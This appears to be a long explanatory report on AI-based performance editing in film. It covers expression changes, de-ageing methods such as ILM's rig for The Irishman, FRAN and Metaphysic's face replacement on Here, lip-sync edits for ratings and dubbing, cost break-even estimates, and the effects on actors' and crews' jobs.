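A diffusion editor makes pictures from noise, much as FacEDiT makes movement. The original video and a typed instruction, such as "make the woman look sad", guide the result. Until recently, such programs were poor at changing expressions in video, and much worse than image editors, because few pairs of before-and-after videos existed to train them.

Xie, Jia and colleagues (2026) used that difference in *Improving and Expanding Video Editing Capabilities Without Videos*. They trained a video editor on single pictures, treated as one-frame videos, and had an image editor correct its direction at every step from noise to picture. Afterward, the video editor could also change expressions in whole clips. Across three video editors, scores for expression changes rose from 1.3–2.2 to 3.5–4.0, while flicker and smoothness hardly changed. Training took at most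 25 hours of processor time.

Those scores came from a language model used to rate whether the edit followed the instruction, matched the source and looked good. Separate measurements covered picture stability, but nobody measured whether the lips still fitted the words. A clip could therefore score well on expression and be useless for dialogue, though it might work for a silent reaction.

*In-Context Sync-LoRA for Portrait Video Editing* (2025) deals with speech more directly. It trains a diffusion editor on happy, angry and other versions of the same face, made with LivePortrait so that their movements match. The editor changes the emotion while keeping the articulation, and it works better than LivePortrait when the head turns far or a hand or microphone covers part of the face. Describing an expression in words still gives only coarse control. *ID-Consistent, Precise Expression Generation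 with Blendshape-Guided Diffusion* (2025), whose main intended uses include film, gets finer control by guiding an image generator with the numbers a face model uses to represent expression.

### Using the actor's own takes

Actors often play a line several ways, so the wanted expression may already exist in another take. Malleson, Bazin and colleagues at Disney Research and the University of Surrey built *FaceDirector* (2015) to blend two such takes, such as a sad one and an angry one. It used neither a neural renderer nor a 3D face model.

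The two takes never have quite the same timing, so the software first works out which frames correspond. It compares the positions of points on the face and the sound in every pair of frames, one from each take, then looks for the sequence of pairs that matches best overall. Using both lets it match frames even when the face is still or the actor is silent. Where neither the face nor the sound changes, the match is ambiguous, so the software leaves those stretches out of the search and fills them in afterwards.

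The editor then draws a curve with values between 0 (the first take) and 1 (the second). At 0.5, the software moves the features of both faces halfway towards each other and mixes the pictures. The curve also controls the timing, so a scene can change gradually from one take's pace to the other's. Head position and background always come from the first take.

Malleson and colleagues warn that blending a happy take and a sad take equally doesn't produce a neutral expression. The corners of the mouth may cancel out, but the lifted cheeks of one take and the drawn brows of the other can both remain, in a combination the actor never played. The method also failed when the actress faced the camera in one take and looked away in the other, or when the two mouth shapes differed too much. It was designed for close and medium shots from the front.

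Commercial performance-transfer tools such as DeepEditor have fewer of these restrictions, and Flawless now advertises finished pictures in up to 8K. DeepEditor's Interpolation control does a similar job to FaceDirector's curve. But DeepEditor doesn't change the eyes, so an editor who moves a laugh from one take to another gets a laughing mouth with the eyes from the take being edited. That can be enough to change the emphasis of a line, but a change from grief to joy would probably look wrong.

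### Where the acting comes from

The methods differ most in what the actor supplied.

| Method | Source of the new expression | What the actor supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FaceDirector | Another take of the same line | Both performances |
| DeepEditor, moving a take | Another take or a new recording | Both performances |
| Sun and colleagues | Patterns in recordings of the same actor | The shot and a set of posed emotions |
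| PerformRecast | Whoever appears in the driving video | The shot, and the expression only if they drive it |
| NED, from a label | Patterns in videos of many people | The shot and a few minutes of footage |
| Xie and colleagues | A written instruction and an image editor's training | The shot |

When an expression is transferred from another take, the actor did make that face while playing that character, so an objection can at least be about which of their own performances was chosen. With NED, the actor supplied the face but did not decide how the character would show fear. With PerformRecast, it depends on who performs the driving video. If the actor does, the process resembles re-recording a line, but if a stand-in does, the expression on the actor's face comes from someone else's performance.

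A transferred expression can misrepresent the original performance even when every movement is the actor's own. For example, an editor can take an actor's smile at a joke and put it into a funeral scene, where it means something different.

### Adding a slight smile

A two-second reaction shot might show a woman listening without expression as a man off screen tells her that her business partner has been arrested. If the director later wants a trace of a smile, there is no lip sync to preserve and no voice that the new expression has to match, because she doesn't speak.

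*EmoTrace-Bench* (2026), a test for video generators, describes a slight smile as slightly parted lips, lifted cheeks and gently narrowed eyes. The numbers in the table are invented, and it uses named controls, which real face models generally lack. It sets the slight smile at 30% of the way from a neutral face to a full smile.

| Control | Neutral | Full smile | Slight smile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
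| Mouth corners raised | 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Lips parted | 0 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Cheeks lifted | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Eyes narrowed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Brows raised | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The value for the eyes becomes 0.1 + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.22. The numbers for identity, head position and lighting don't change. If the smile grows over 12 frames (half a second), its strength rises by 0.025 per frame. A tool that can't alter the eyes would leave them at 0.1, and the smile might look polite or forced.

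With the neutral face, the woman can seem shocked or simply careful. With the smile, she seems pleased, and viewers may suspect that she reported her partner to the police. The smile's timing matters as much as its strength. If it starts after the man has finished speaking, she seems to be enjoying the news, but if it starts before he says who was arrested, she seems to have known already. Moving the same 12 frames a second earlier could make her look like a conspirator instead of a bystander, even if the actress played every scene believing that her character was innocent.

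## How are actors made younger or older, and how are faces replaced?

Unlike the edits described so far, which change what a face does, a change of age should keep the performance and alter the face itself. Film-makers can build a computer-generated younger head and drive it with the actor's movements, or use a neural network to retouch the skin in each frame. They can also train a network on old footage and have it draw the younger face over the present one. This last method can also replace one person's face with another's.

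### A computer-generated face for *The Irishman*

Martin Scorsese's *The Irishman* (2019) covers half a century, and Robert De Niro was 76 when it came out. According to fxguide's *De-aging the Irishman (updated)*, he plays the hitman Frank Sheeran at 24, 36, 41, 42, 47 and 55 as well as at his own age. Pablo Helman of Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), the effects supervisor, began work in 2015. Studios then usually relied on facial markers and head-mounted cameras, as Weta later did for *Gemini Man*. De Niro refused both because he wanted to act on the set, in the film's lighting, with the other actors.

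Helman explained in Digital Trends' *The Irishman's FX team invented bleeding-edge tech to subtly de-age De Niro* that he ruled out putting De Niro's face on a younger man because the film jumps back and forth in time, so he would have had to replace bodies over and over. He also ruled out casting three additional younger actors, because that would have weakened the connection Scorsese wanted audiences to feel between the characters at different ages.

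ILM built a rig with three cameras. The middle one shot the film, and the two beside it recorded the face from other angles so that software could work out its shape by triangulation. A point on the face appears in a slightly different place in each camera's picture, and the shift is larger for nearer points. For two cameras pointing the same way,

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × distance between cameras ÷ distance to the point

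Suppose the focal length is 5,000 pixels and the cameras are half a meter apart (both numbers are invented). The tip of a nose 2 meters away shifts by 1,250 pixels, and a cheek 2 centimeters further back shifts by about 1,238. The software uses that 12-pixel difference to calculate how far the nose sticks out. Helman says this gave ILM the equivalent of thousands of markers on a face instead of 200.

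Triangulation works only if the software can find the same point in each picture, which is hard on the dark side of a face. The side cameras therefore recorded infrared light from rings of lamps around their lenses. The infrared light covered the face evenly and was invisible to the main camera, so the cinematographer, Rodrigo Prieto, could light scenes as he liked. He told ARRI Rental, which helped build the rig, that the side cameras had to record the performance without any of the set's lighting.

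Infrared couldn't pass through the leaded windshields of old cars, so the crew took the windshields out. Cigarette smoke also hid the actors' faces from the side cameras, so much of the smoke in the film is digital. The rig weighed 64 pounds, too much for a Steadicam, a harness that steadies a camera carried by its operator.

ILM also scanned the actors. As the Motion Picture Association's *De-Aging the Iconic Actors of Martin Scorsese's The Irishman* describes, it filmed each of them separately making a wide range of facial movements. From this material, it built a 3D double of each actor at his present age, and then younger versions. Each shot went through four steps:

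1. ILM used laser measurements of the set and photographs of its lighting to work out the position and movement of the cameras.
2. The same data gave the position, strength and color of every lamp, and the team added the infrared lamps to these.
3. ILM's software, Flux, reshaped the present-day double in every frame until it matched the filmed face.
4. ILM transferred the movement to the younger double, and artists combined the finished face with the filmed shot.

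The transfer, known as retargeting, is difficult because the same movement looks different on a different face. The Conversation gives the extreme example of *The Polar Express* (2004), in which Tom Hanks's facial movements animated the face of a nine-year-old boy. Much of the subtlety of Hanks's acting was lost, and critics found the boy lifeless. De Niro's younger face was much closer to his own than the boy's was to Hanks's.

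Helman says that nobody animated the faces by hand and that "we did not change one blink". ILM's facial-capture supervisor says on the website of Pixar's rendering software that Flux transferred the acting to a facial rig controlled by a library of modeled shapes. Both accounts can be true if the captured data, rather than animators, moved the rig. But Helman also says that the team sometimes had to adjust the result with those shapes, so the performance did not reach the screen entirely unchanged.

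Scorsese wanted ILM to create younger versions of the characters, not the actors, so the young Russell Bufalino is thinner than Joe Pesci was at that age. The program Face Finder searched the actors' old films for comparable images, such as De Niro's eyes at a particular age in an interior scene. Artists checked their work against these images but did not paste them into the film. Make-up was enough for Sheeran in his mid-fifties. According to HeraldNet's *Hollywood found the fountain of youth to make The Irishman*, the make-up artist Carla White covered De Niro's eye bags with prosthetics and pulled back the skin of his neck.

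### Retouching the filmed face

ILM's rig can't help if a director decides after the shoot that an actor should look younger. Artists can work directly on the filmed picture, without a scan. Guy Williams of Weta told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the company Lola had long done this by tracking "young patches onto old faces". Such work is often done frame by frame, and a single shot can take several days, according to *Production-Ready Face Re-Aging for Visual Effects* (Zoss, Chandran and colleagues, 2022). The paper's own method, FRAN, developed mainly at Disney, takes just under five seconds a frame, or about six minutes for a three-second shot.

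A neural network would ideally learn ageing from pairs of pictures that show one person at two ages with the same expression, pose and lighting, but nobody can photograph such pairs. Software that generates artificial faces could age those faces convincingly. It did badly with real people, because to edit a real face it first has to find the closest face it can generate, which is always a slightly different person.

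Zoss and colleagues therefore used this software only on artificial people. They generated 2,000 of them, each at 14 ages between 18 and 85. Any of the 14 ages can be the starting point and any can be the target, so each person supplies 14 × 14 = 196 pairs, or 392,000 in total for all 2,000 people.

FRAN receives the filmed picture and two maps of the same size, which give the present age and the desired age at every pixel. It then predicts a correction to the picture:

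new pixel = filmed pixel + predicted change

If a wrinkle has a brightness of 90 and the skin beside it 130, adding 35 to the wrinkle and nothing to the skin almost removes the wrinkle. The actor stays recognizable because the network, FRAN, corrects the existing face instead of drawing one from scratch. The corrections can also alter shapes slightly. When FRAN makes a person older, it thins the lips and enlarges the nose and ear lobes.

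During training, FRAN's result had to match the correct picture pixel by pixel and in general appearance. Like the renderer of Fried and colleagues, FRAN also had to fool a second network. The researchers trained that network to reject both generated pictures and pictures labeled with the wrong age, so FRAN's faces had to look realistic and the right age.

The two maps also let artists paint the area around the eyes as 18 while leaving the rest of the face at its filmed age, or raise the target age during a shot so that the actor appears to grow old while speaking. Artists can also enter a false starting age. If the map gives a 45-year-old man's age as 80 and the artist asks for 20, he looks younger than he would with the correct starting age. A mask limits the change to skin, because otherwise the background changes too. Artists can't ask for a particular wrinkle or mole.

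In a test with 32 people, a clear majority preferred FRAN to four other systems, both for keeping the person's identity and for reaching the right age. But they judged only still pictures, and FRAN's main advantage is supposed to be its stability in video. In another test, which used software to estimate age, FRAN's results missed the target age by 21% on real photographs (about eight years for a target of 40) and by 13% on artificial faces. The results also stayed closer to the originals for real faces than for artificial ones. Both findings would make sense if FRAN changes real faces less than the artificial faces it was trained on, although the software's age estimates also contain errors.

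FRAN works only on adults, and it doesn't turn hair gray or control how a face changes with weight. Zoss and colleagues expect productions to handle hair and costume on set and to cast children for childhood scenes.

FRAN also has no information about what the actor looked like when young, so it can make a man of 46 look 20, but not necessarily as he looked at 20. That may not matter with an unfamiliar actor, but many viewers remember De Niro in his thirties. *MyTimeMachine* (2024) addresses this by fitting the change of age to one person. *Face Time Traveller* (2026) uses a diffusion model and presents film as one application. In one demonstration, it ages a person from 40 to 60 and then back to 40. Recovering the original face shows that the model preserved the person's identity, but the face at 60 could still have been wrong.

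### Replacing the face with a learned one

Face replacement can use real footage of the younger actor. The common design has one network, the encoder, which reduces a picture of a face to a short code, and two others, the decoders, which turn codes back into pictures. Both people share the encoder, but each has their own decoder:

- Training on person A: A's picture → shared encoder → decoder A → A's picture
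- Training on person B: B's picture → shared encoder → decoder B → B's picture
- Replacement: A's picture → shared encoder → decoder B → B's face with A's expression

For de-ageing, A is the actor today and B is the same actor decades ago.

The design works because decoder B only draws B. It can learn B's nose and skin permanently, and it needs the code only for what varies from frame to frame, such as expression, head position and lighting. Suppose the code has just two numbers, one for how far the mouth is open and one for the angle of the head. (Real codes are much longer.) A frame of A with his mouth wide open and his head turned 10 degrees becomes (0.8, 10). Decoder B has learned from B's own footage what B looks like at (0.8, 10), so it draws B with an open mouth and a turned head.

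This requires the encoder to give A's open mouth and B's open mouth similar codes. Training doesn't check this directly, because nobody has a correct picture of B making A's expression. The encoder learns similar codes because sharing them is an efficient way to encode both people's faces.

Naruniec, Helminger and colleagues (2020), in *High-Resolution Neural Face Swapping for Visual Effects*, extended the design to more people. Their system, also from Disney, had one encoder and eight decoders for six volunteers, two of whom they had filmed in two kinds of light. Training on more people improved the expressions, and the larger system was better at drawing closed eyes or a tongue sticking out on people whose own footage didn't show these.

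Each training recording lasted two to four minutes, or 3,000 to 6,000 frames, and showed a volunteer reading aloud or talking about the weather. Training for two people took about three days on one graphics card. The variety of the footage matters more than its length, because a decoder has difficulty with anything missing from its training footage. Faces in profile came out blurred when the footage contained few of them.

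A decoder can also reproduce expressions from its training footage. One volunteer had squinted in the sun during the outdoor recording, and the decoder trained on it made his eyes narrower than the one trained on his indoor recording did. Similarly, a younger face learned from an actor's old films might include expressions from those roles.

The new face then has to fit the shot. Naruniec and colleagues keep the broad pattern of light from the filmed face, take the detail from the new one and adjust its contrast. The face would tremble if the software located the eyes and mouth slightly differently in each frame, so they measure these positions nine times, from shifted starting points, and use the average. Their faces are 1,024 pixels square, far sharper than those from the open-source programs they used for comparison. A hand in front of the face can turn partly transparent, and the method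 can't handle glasses. The head also keeps its original shape, so a thin-faced actor can't fully become a round-faced one.

Since then, researchers have tried to avoid separate training for each person. The 2026 survey of face swapping by Li and colleagues lists several "subject-agnostic" and "one-shot" methods, and others designed to handle unusual head positions and obstructions. A single photograph may be enough to produce a recognizable face, but it doesn't show how that person smiles.

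### Swapping faces live on *Here*

The film *Here* applied learned face replacement to whole performances. According to fxguide's *fxpodcast #379*, it has more than 53 minutes of complete face replacement, mostly by Metaphysic. The company trained separate models for Tom Hanks at five ages, Robin Wright at four, and Paul Bettany and Kelly Reilly at two each. It keeps its network design secret, so it isn't clear how closely it follows the shared-encoder method, but the process is similar. A network learns from footage of the actor when younger, and a filmed performance then drives it.

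Hanks and Wright suited this method because their films had recorded them at many ages, from different angles and in different light. Moltenbrey reports in *A sense of place* that artists refined the models after training. During the shoot, a fast version showed the young faces on a monitor beside the ordinary picture, with a delay of about six frames (a quarter of a second). Software identified each actor so that each got the right face. The actors' own monitor, which had a two-frame delay, was called the "youth mirror".

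The live swap still required work after filming, so Moltenbrey overstates when she writes that it eliminated the extensive post-filming work de-ageing used to need. She also reports that artists had to improve the images for 4K, and fxguide describes the final shots as a mixture of several neural renders and ordinary compositing, with difficult head turns needing particular skill. Artists also corrected where the characters were looking and adjusted "the amplitude of emotions". These changes are performance editing as well as de-ageing by the definition used here, and they go further than Helman says ILM went on *The Irishman*.

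Metaphysic's system could also make actors look older. Wright wore prosthetics for the last scenes, and the company used similar methods to add fine wrinkles to them and make the skin look more translucent.

### How the methods compare

| | Computer-generated face | Re-ageing network | Learned face replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | *The Irishman* | FRAN | *Here* |
| What the actor does | Sits for scans, then acts in front of a special rig | Only the filmed performance | The filmed performance, sometimes with a live preview |
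| Data | Scans, three camera views, measurements of the set | Artificial people, but no earlier footage of the actor | Varied footage of the face to be put in, for each age |
| Artists' work | Modeling each age, rendering, compositing | Painting age maps, checking, finishing | Choosing footage, refining models, compositing |
| Typical problems | Smoke, windshields, a heavy rig, retargeting | Gray hair, weight, likeness to the real younger actor | Profiles, hands, glasses, head shape, unfamiliar expressions |

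Most of this information comes from the people who built or used the systems, who had reason to show them at their best. Still, the methods clearly differ in what the actor has to do. ILM needed De Niro's cooperation to make him look younger, because he had to come in for scans and act in front of the rig. A studio could run FRAN on any suitable shot it already had, without involving the actor. Face replacement falls in between, since the studio needs footage of the younger face but can take it from old films.

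All three methods preserve the facial acting of the person who was in front of the camera, even if that person is a double.

### Why the body, walk and voice stay the same age

These methods change only the face, so on *The Irishman* ILM had to alter the actors' bodies separately in hundreds of shots and do a lot of work on their hands. In the wartime scenes, artists made De Niro's whole body look thinner and younger.

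Movement is much harder to correct than shape. An artist can narrow a waist in every frame, but if a man gets up slowly, his slowness runs through the whole shot. Speeding him up would change his balance, the way his clothes move and his contact with the chair, and would put him out of time with the other actors. Facial movements also keep the actor's age, so if ILM really did not change a blink, the young Sheeran blinks like a man in his seventies.

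Scorsese tried to solve this on set. At the film's premiere, he said that youth was also a matter of posture, movement and "clarity of the eyes" (Bedford + Bowery, 2019). The production hired Gary Tacon, a former stuntman, as a movement coach. iNFOnews' *On 'Irishman,' teaching De Niro and Pacino to act younger* describes how Al Pacino, at 79, had to jump out of a chair as Jimmy Hoffa in his forties but didn't get up quickly. When Pacino walked up to a house too hunched, Tacon told him to look at the number above the door and not to grab the railing, which made him straighten up.

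The coaching helped only partly. iNFOnews found some scenes stiff, including one in which De Niro's character beats a man on the sidewalk. De Niro told MiNDFOOD that "things creep through" however hard the actors tried.

A 2010 study gives some reason to prioritize the face. Viewers were more sensitive to distortions in computer-generated faces than to larger distortions in bodies, according to a former Disney researcher who took part in the study and wrote about it in The Conversation. But the study dealt with visible faults in animated characters. An old man's walk is not a fault in the image, and viewers might find it odd only because his face has been made young.

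A younger double would move correctly for the character's age, but the production would have to get the star's acting another way. The makers of *Here* tested doubles and found they worked much less well than the original actors. They relied instead on the live preview, which let Hanks and Wright see when a movement looked too old for the face.

De-aging an actor's face doesn't change their voice, which still sounds older. For *Here*, the voice-software company Respeecher and the sound studio Skywalker Sound made the actors' voices sound younger in a separate process.

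### Productions of 2025 and 2026

*Sinners* (2025) used face replacement without changing the actor's age. Michael B. Jordan plays twins, Smoke and Stack. He acted each scene as one brother opposite a double, Percy Bell, then repeated it as the other, and the effects team joined the two shots. Joining shots doesn't work when the brothers touch. For those scenes, Screen Daily reports, Jordan wore a "halo", a carbon-fiber ring with ten small cameras pointed at his head.

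Rising Sun Pictures then replaced the head with help from its REVIZE machine-learning tools. Michael Ralla, one of the effects supervisors, told befores & afters (2025) that asking Jordan to re-enact a take alone in a trailer "was just never going to work". The halo instead recorded his acting during the scene. Ralla also said in *'Sinners' VFX*, an interview with creativetechorbit, that the company always had to replace the full head, which was new for it. Replacing the whole head avoids the mismatched head shapes that limited Naruniec and colleagues' method.

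In 2026, David Fincher confirmed that he had used AI in *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, a Netflix film with Brad Pitt. Strange (2026) writes in *Did David Fincher's AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint* that Fincher used it throughout the film. Fincher compared the technology with the effects for *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008), in which Pitt's character ages backwards. Those effects took three years, according to The News International's *David Fincher justifies AI use* (2026).

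Andy Serkis says AI will do "a little bit of de-aging for some of the characters" in *The Hunt for Gollum*, according to ComicBookMovie.com's *The Lord Of The Rings* (2026). Results still vary between productions, and in September 2026 AV Club's *Why de-aging is always a crapshoot* (2026) still described Hollywood de-ageing as a gamble.

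## Which edits have reached released films, and what do they save?

Most of the edits film-makers have publicly acknowledged, apart from de-ageing, change what an actor says, usually to get a milder age rating or to sell the film in another language. Nearly all the figures come from the companies that did the work or from film-makers who were pleased with it, so the claimed savings need some checking.

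### Edits for a rating

*Fall* cost about $3 million, and its producers couldn't afford to reshoot the scenes in which the two leads swear. PetaPixel, drawing on Variety, reports that Flawless changed the swear words and a few other lines in two weeks, late in post-production, and that a reshoot would have cost millions of dollars and taken several weeks, if not months. The cost estimate looks high, since even $2 million would have been two-thirds of the cost of the whole film, spent on replacing about three dozen words. Mann, who said the film lacked the money and time for a reshoot, was also joint head of Flawless. PetaPixel doesn't give the price of the edit.

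TNW reports that *Fall* grossed $21 million. The film's entry in UCSF's Smokefree Media database lists $7.2 million and 787,799 tickets. The lower figure probably covers only American cinemas, since it works out at about $9 a ticket. We can't tell how much the PG-13 rating added to the gross, because no R-rated version was released in America for comparison.

*Playdate* (2025), a comedy with Kevin James, Isla Fisher and Alan Ritchson, needed only five new lines. Flawless' *How Playdate Secured a PG-13 Using DeepEditor* is the vendor's own account and includes an interview with the producer Jason Benoit. After test screenings, the studio wanted a PG-13 rating. The crew had rushed to shoot one of the scenes with swearing in a park as the sun went down, and hadn't filmed a clean version. The editor searched the other takes but found them less funny. Cutting the lines would have removed the jokes,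 and a dubbed word wouldn't have matched the lips in a close-up. Benoit ruled out a reshoot because of the cost and because the actors had moved on to other work, one of them in Australia.

The team recorded trial lines the same length as the originals and showed the director rough drafts. The cast then recorded several versions. Besides removing swear words, the edit changed at least one joke, turning an insult into "bucktooth bitch". Flawless doesn't say what the work cost or how long it took. Benoit credits the new rating with helping *Playdate* reach number one on Prime Video in 46 countries. He may be right, since families could watch it, but a film with these actors might have done well anyway.

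### Edits for another language

*Watch the Skies* is a Swedish science-fiction film originally called *UFO Sweden*. For its American release in May 2025, the original actors re-recorded their dialogue in English and Flawless altered their faces to match, according to Gizmodo's *AMC Premiering Swedish Movie In English Using AI-Powered ‘Visual Dubbing’*. A critic's blog post, *Watch the Skies’ A.I. Dubbing Sets Dangerous Prescedent*, cites Variety in reporting a release in 100 AMC cinemas.

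Flawless and the distributor, XYZ Films, called *Watch the Skies* the first full-length cinema release to use AI for "immersive dubbing" in a press release quoted in JoBlo's *Watch the Skies trailer*. *How AI can make foreign language films more immersive* (Li, 2025) describes an English version of *The Champion*, a Polish film about a boxer imprisoned at Auschwitz, as the first full-length film adapted with facial reenactment. Li worked on the research project behind it, and a large streaming company later bought the result. Both claims can be true, since the one for *Watch the Skies* covers only cinema releases. More films of this kind should follow in the United States, including the German drama *The Light*, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Hollywood Discovers Saarbrücken-Based Research for the Film Industry*. One of the institute's directors works closely with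 Flawless.

Indian studios have a stronger commercial reason to do this, because one film may need versions in several Indian languages. The startup NeuralGarage altered all of *War 2* (August 2025), including its IMAX version, from Hindi to Telugu. Jr NTR, one of the stars, speaks Telugu but had acted in Hindi, so his mouth movements needed changing too. The film received a certificate as an original Telugu production rather than a dub, according to *Indian startup claims to solve Bollywood’s dubbing dilemma with AI lip-syncing*. In 2026 the company converted *Krishnavataram* from Hindi into Tamil, Telugu and English. These details come from a company press release reproduced in exchange4media's *NeuralGarage’s VisualDub enables lip-sync for multi-language theatrical films* (2026), which gives no prices or schedules.

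In September 2026 Amazon released altered versions of the first two seasons of *Maxton Hall*, a German romance and Prime Video's most-watched international original series. Dubbing actors recorded the English dialogue, and software then changed the on-screen actors' lips to match. The third season is due in the same form on December 9. Viewers have to pick the version labeled "with Lip Sync for English Dub", Stuff reports, and the unaltered series remains available. Amazon hasn't explained which AI systems it uses or how much work people still do by hand, according to TechSpot's *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI to make dubbed actors' mouths match* (2026).

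### A reshoot and an edit compared

Flawless charges for each face altered in each shot, according to its *DeepEditor Token Types & Pricing*, so giving two people new lines in a shot costs twice as much as giving one person new lines. A draft costs $30. A finished version costs $350 for release in one or two countries, $875 for worldwide streaming and broadcast, and $3,500 for worldwide cinema release. Large customers can negotiate discounts.

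The example is a one-day reshoot with two actors who have to fly in. Every amount in the table is an assumption chosen to represent a modest production.

| One reshoot day | Assumed cost |
| --- | --- |
| Crew of 40 at $600 each | $24,000 |
| Two actors, two days each with travel, at $2,500 a day | $10,000 |
| Hiring or rebuilding the set | $18,000 |
| Cameras, lights, vehicles and food | $10,000 |
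| Flights and hotels | $8,000 |
| Total | $70,000 |

An edit needs a voice recording from each actor, at an assumed $1,500 for the actor and the studio together, or $3,000 for two. For a worldwide cinema release, each shot then costs $3,500 for the finished version, $90 for three drafts and an assumed $410 for half a day of an effects artist's time, to check the shot and match the grain. That makes $4,000 a shot:

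cost of edit = $3,000 + $4,000 × number of shots

The edit and the reshoot cost the same when this equals $70,000, at 16.75 shots. The edit is therefore cheaper than a one-day reshoot for up to 16 shots. For 17 or more, the reshoot is cheaper if the crew can film them all in a day.

| Release | Full cost per shot | Most shots for which the edit is cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worldwide cinema | $4,000 | 16 |
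| Worldwide streaming | $1,375 | 48 |
| One or two countries | $850 | 78 |

For a cinema release, editing and reshooting are closer in cost than the advertising for these tools suggests. If all the bad lines are in one scene, a quick crew might reshoot 16 or more shots in a day and also get new eye and body movements and new camera angles, which DeepEditor cannot supply. The break-even point also depends heavily on the assumed cost of a reshoot day. At $35,000 a day it falls to 8 shots, and at $200,000 it rises to about 49.

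Edits save much more when the lines are scattered across the film, because a reshoot then needs several sets. *Playdate* had five lines to change in several scenes and a worldwide streaming release. With one face per shot and two actors, the formula gives just under $10,000 for the edit, while three reshoot days in three places would cost $210,000.

*Fall* had 36 swear words. If each was in a separate shot, the same work would cost $147,000 at today's cinema prices. That is about 5% of the film's budget, or the cost of 2.1 reshoot days at an assumed $70,000 a day. Mann says a single scene can take half a day or more to shoot, so two days would hardly have been enough, and the edit probably did save money. But $2 million would pay for four weeks of shooting at that rate, so a saving in the millions is plausible only if the scenes on the tower were unusually expensive to film.

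### The cost of de-ageing

Studios seldom publish the cost of de-ageing separately from the rest of a film's effects. Dominic Lees, a film-making researcher, made one of the few comparisons of staffing in the University of Reading's *Expert comment* (2023). He noted that *The Polar Express* had employed 384 skilled effects technicians and predicted that *Here* would need "only a small team". The comparison shows little because the technicians on *The Polar Express* had to create an entire animated film, including its train, snow and every character, while the makers of *Here* filmed real actors on a set.

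Working time gives a better idea of the possible saving. *Here* has about 53 minutes of replaced faces, or 76,320 frames at 24 frames a second. Retouching a face by hand can take several days per shot. Assuming three days for a three-second shot, 53 minutes would take one artist 3,180 working days, or nearly 14 years. A network as fast as Disney's FRAN, at five seconds a frame, would need about 106 hours. The production can't have saved that much, because artists still had to finish Metaphysic's faces by hand. But even if that took a quarter of the work of full hand retouching, the production would have saved more than ten years of one artist's time.

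### Who gains and who loses work

Editing the ten-shot version of the cinema example costs $43,000, which is $27,000 less than reshooting it. The reshoot would give 40 crew members a day's work and each actor two paid days, while the edit gives each actor one recording session and an effects artist about five days' work. Most of the money spent on the edit goes to the software company.

An edit takes work from the people a reshoot would have employed only if the producer would otherwise have paid for the reshoot. The makers of *Fall* and *Playdate* say they would not have done so. If that is true, the edits on these films gave the actors an extra recording session and took no days away from the crew. But at a large studio that routinely budgets for reshoots, an edit may well replace a shooting day.

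Actors also lose the recording session if the editor moves a performance from another take, because the production already has the picture and the sound. Film scholar Christopher Holliday warns in King's College London's *AI technology could threaten actors' control over own likeness* (2024) that actors' faces and voices could appear in work they took no part in and weren't paid for.

The effect on dubbing actors depends on who speaks the new language. The Swedish cast of *Watch the Skies* recorded their own English dialogue, so they earned money that might have gone to English-speaking dubbing actors. This works only if the cast can act in the second language. On *Maxton Hall*, the dubbing actors kept their jobs, and the edit may help them because they no longer have to fit a translation to German mouth movements. For the Telugu version of *War 2*, Yash Raj Films used AI to make dubbing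 artists sound like the star Hrithik Roshan, according to a Bollywood Hungama report quoted by LatestLY. The artists still had work, but dubbing actors are easier to replace when audiences don't hear their real voices.

Dubbing actors have reason to worry about the next step, in which software supplies the voice too. Some in Germany were in a dispute with Netflix in early 2026, which *Netflix, AI and dubbing artists* (Fontana, 2026) treats as a sign of "a profession on the brink".

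Beier (2026), in *Beauty Box 6.5 Finds Teeth So You Don’t Have To for Editors*, describes a retouching program that finds an actor's teeth and whitens them. An effects artist or retoucher might once have outlined the teeth by hand, but an editor can now do the job alone. This gives editors more control but probably also some extra work, for which they may not be paid.

### Have the predicted job losses happened?

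Lees made his comparison with *The Polar Express* as part of a February 2023 forecast that deepfakes would cause big job cuts in film, with visual effects as his main example. Hannan (2026) reports in *AI & the Film Industry* that Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and that production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026.

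These figures fit the forecast but do little to confirm it. They cover all film and television work, including drivers and camera crews, and don't count effects artists separately. Much of the effects work on American films is also done outside Los Angeles, so the figures might not include job losses elsewhere.

The timing of the job losses isn't clear evidence that face editing caused them either. DeepEditor was still taking applications for early access in January 2025, 27 months into the 40-month fall in production jobs. The 2023 actors' strike stopped many productions, but it can't by itself explain why employment was still so low in 2026. Employment could also fall without AI if streaming companies ordered fewer series or productions moved to cheaper places.

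Lees was partly wrong about *Here*. Wright still wore prosthetics and the live faces weren't finished pictures, although Lees had written that the technology would need no make-up or prosthetics and would transform the actors instantly. AI may still have reduced the number of effects jobs, but showing this would take employment figures for effects companies in several countries. Ideally the figures would be broken down by task, since retouchers could be losing work while the people who finish AI-made shots are gaining it.

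### Cheaper edits can mean more edits

A lower price per shot doesn't necessarily reduce what a production spends. If altering a shot used to cost $20,000, a film with $40,000 to spend could alter two. At $1,375 a shot, the same budget pays for 29. A director who now alters 40 shots spends $55,000, more than before, and the actors have 38 more altered shots to approve. The old price and the numbers of shots are invented, but 40 is a realistic number, given that Hall changed about a hundred lines in each film he cut.

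Flawless encourages this kind of experiment, advertising that there is "no risk in exploring". Its $30 drafts let an editor try ten wordings of a line for $300. It also sells edits unrelated to ratings or translation. Flawless (2025) promotes re-recorded lines for shots in which the speaker is visible, performance transfer, and a "muting" tool for controlling a scene's rhythm, which few producers would have paid for a reshoot to fix.

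Cheap editing tools can also change what happens on set. The *Playdate* crew accidentally failed to film clean takes, but a crew that knows it can fix the swearing later has less reason to film them. Mann told TNW that he had again written too many swear words into the sequel to *Fall*, but this time he and his colleagues discussed the limit during production.

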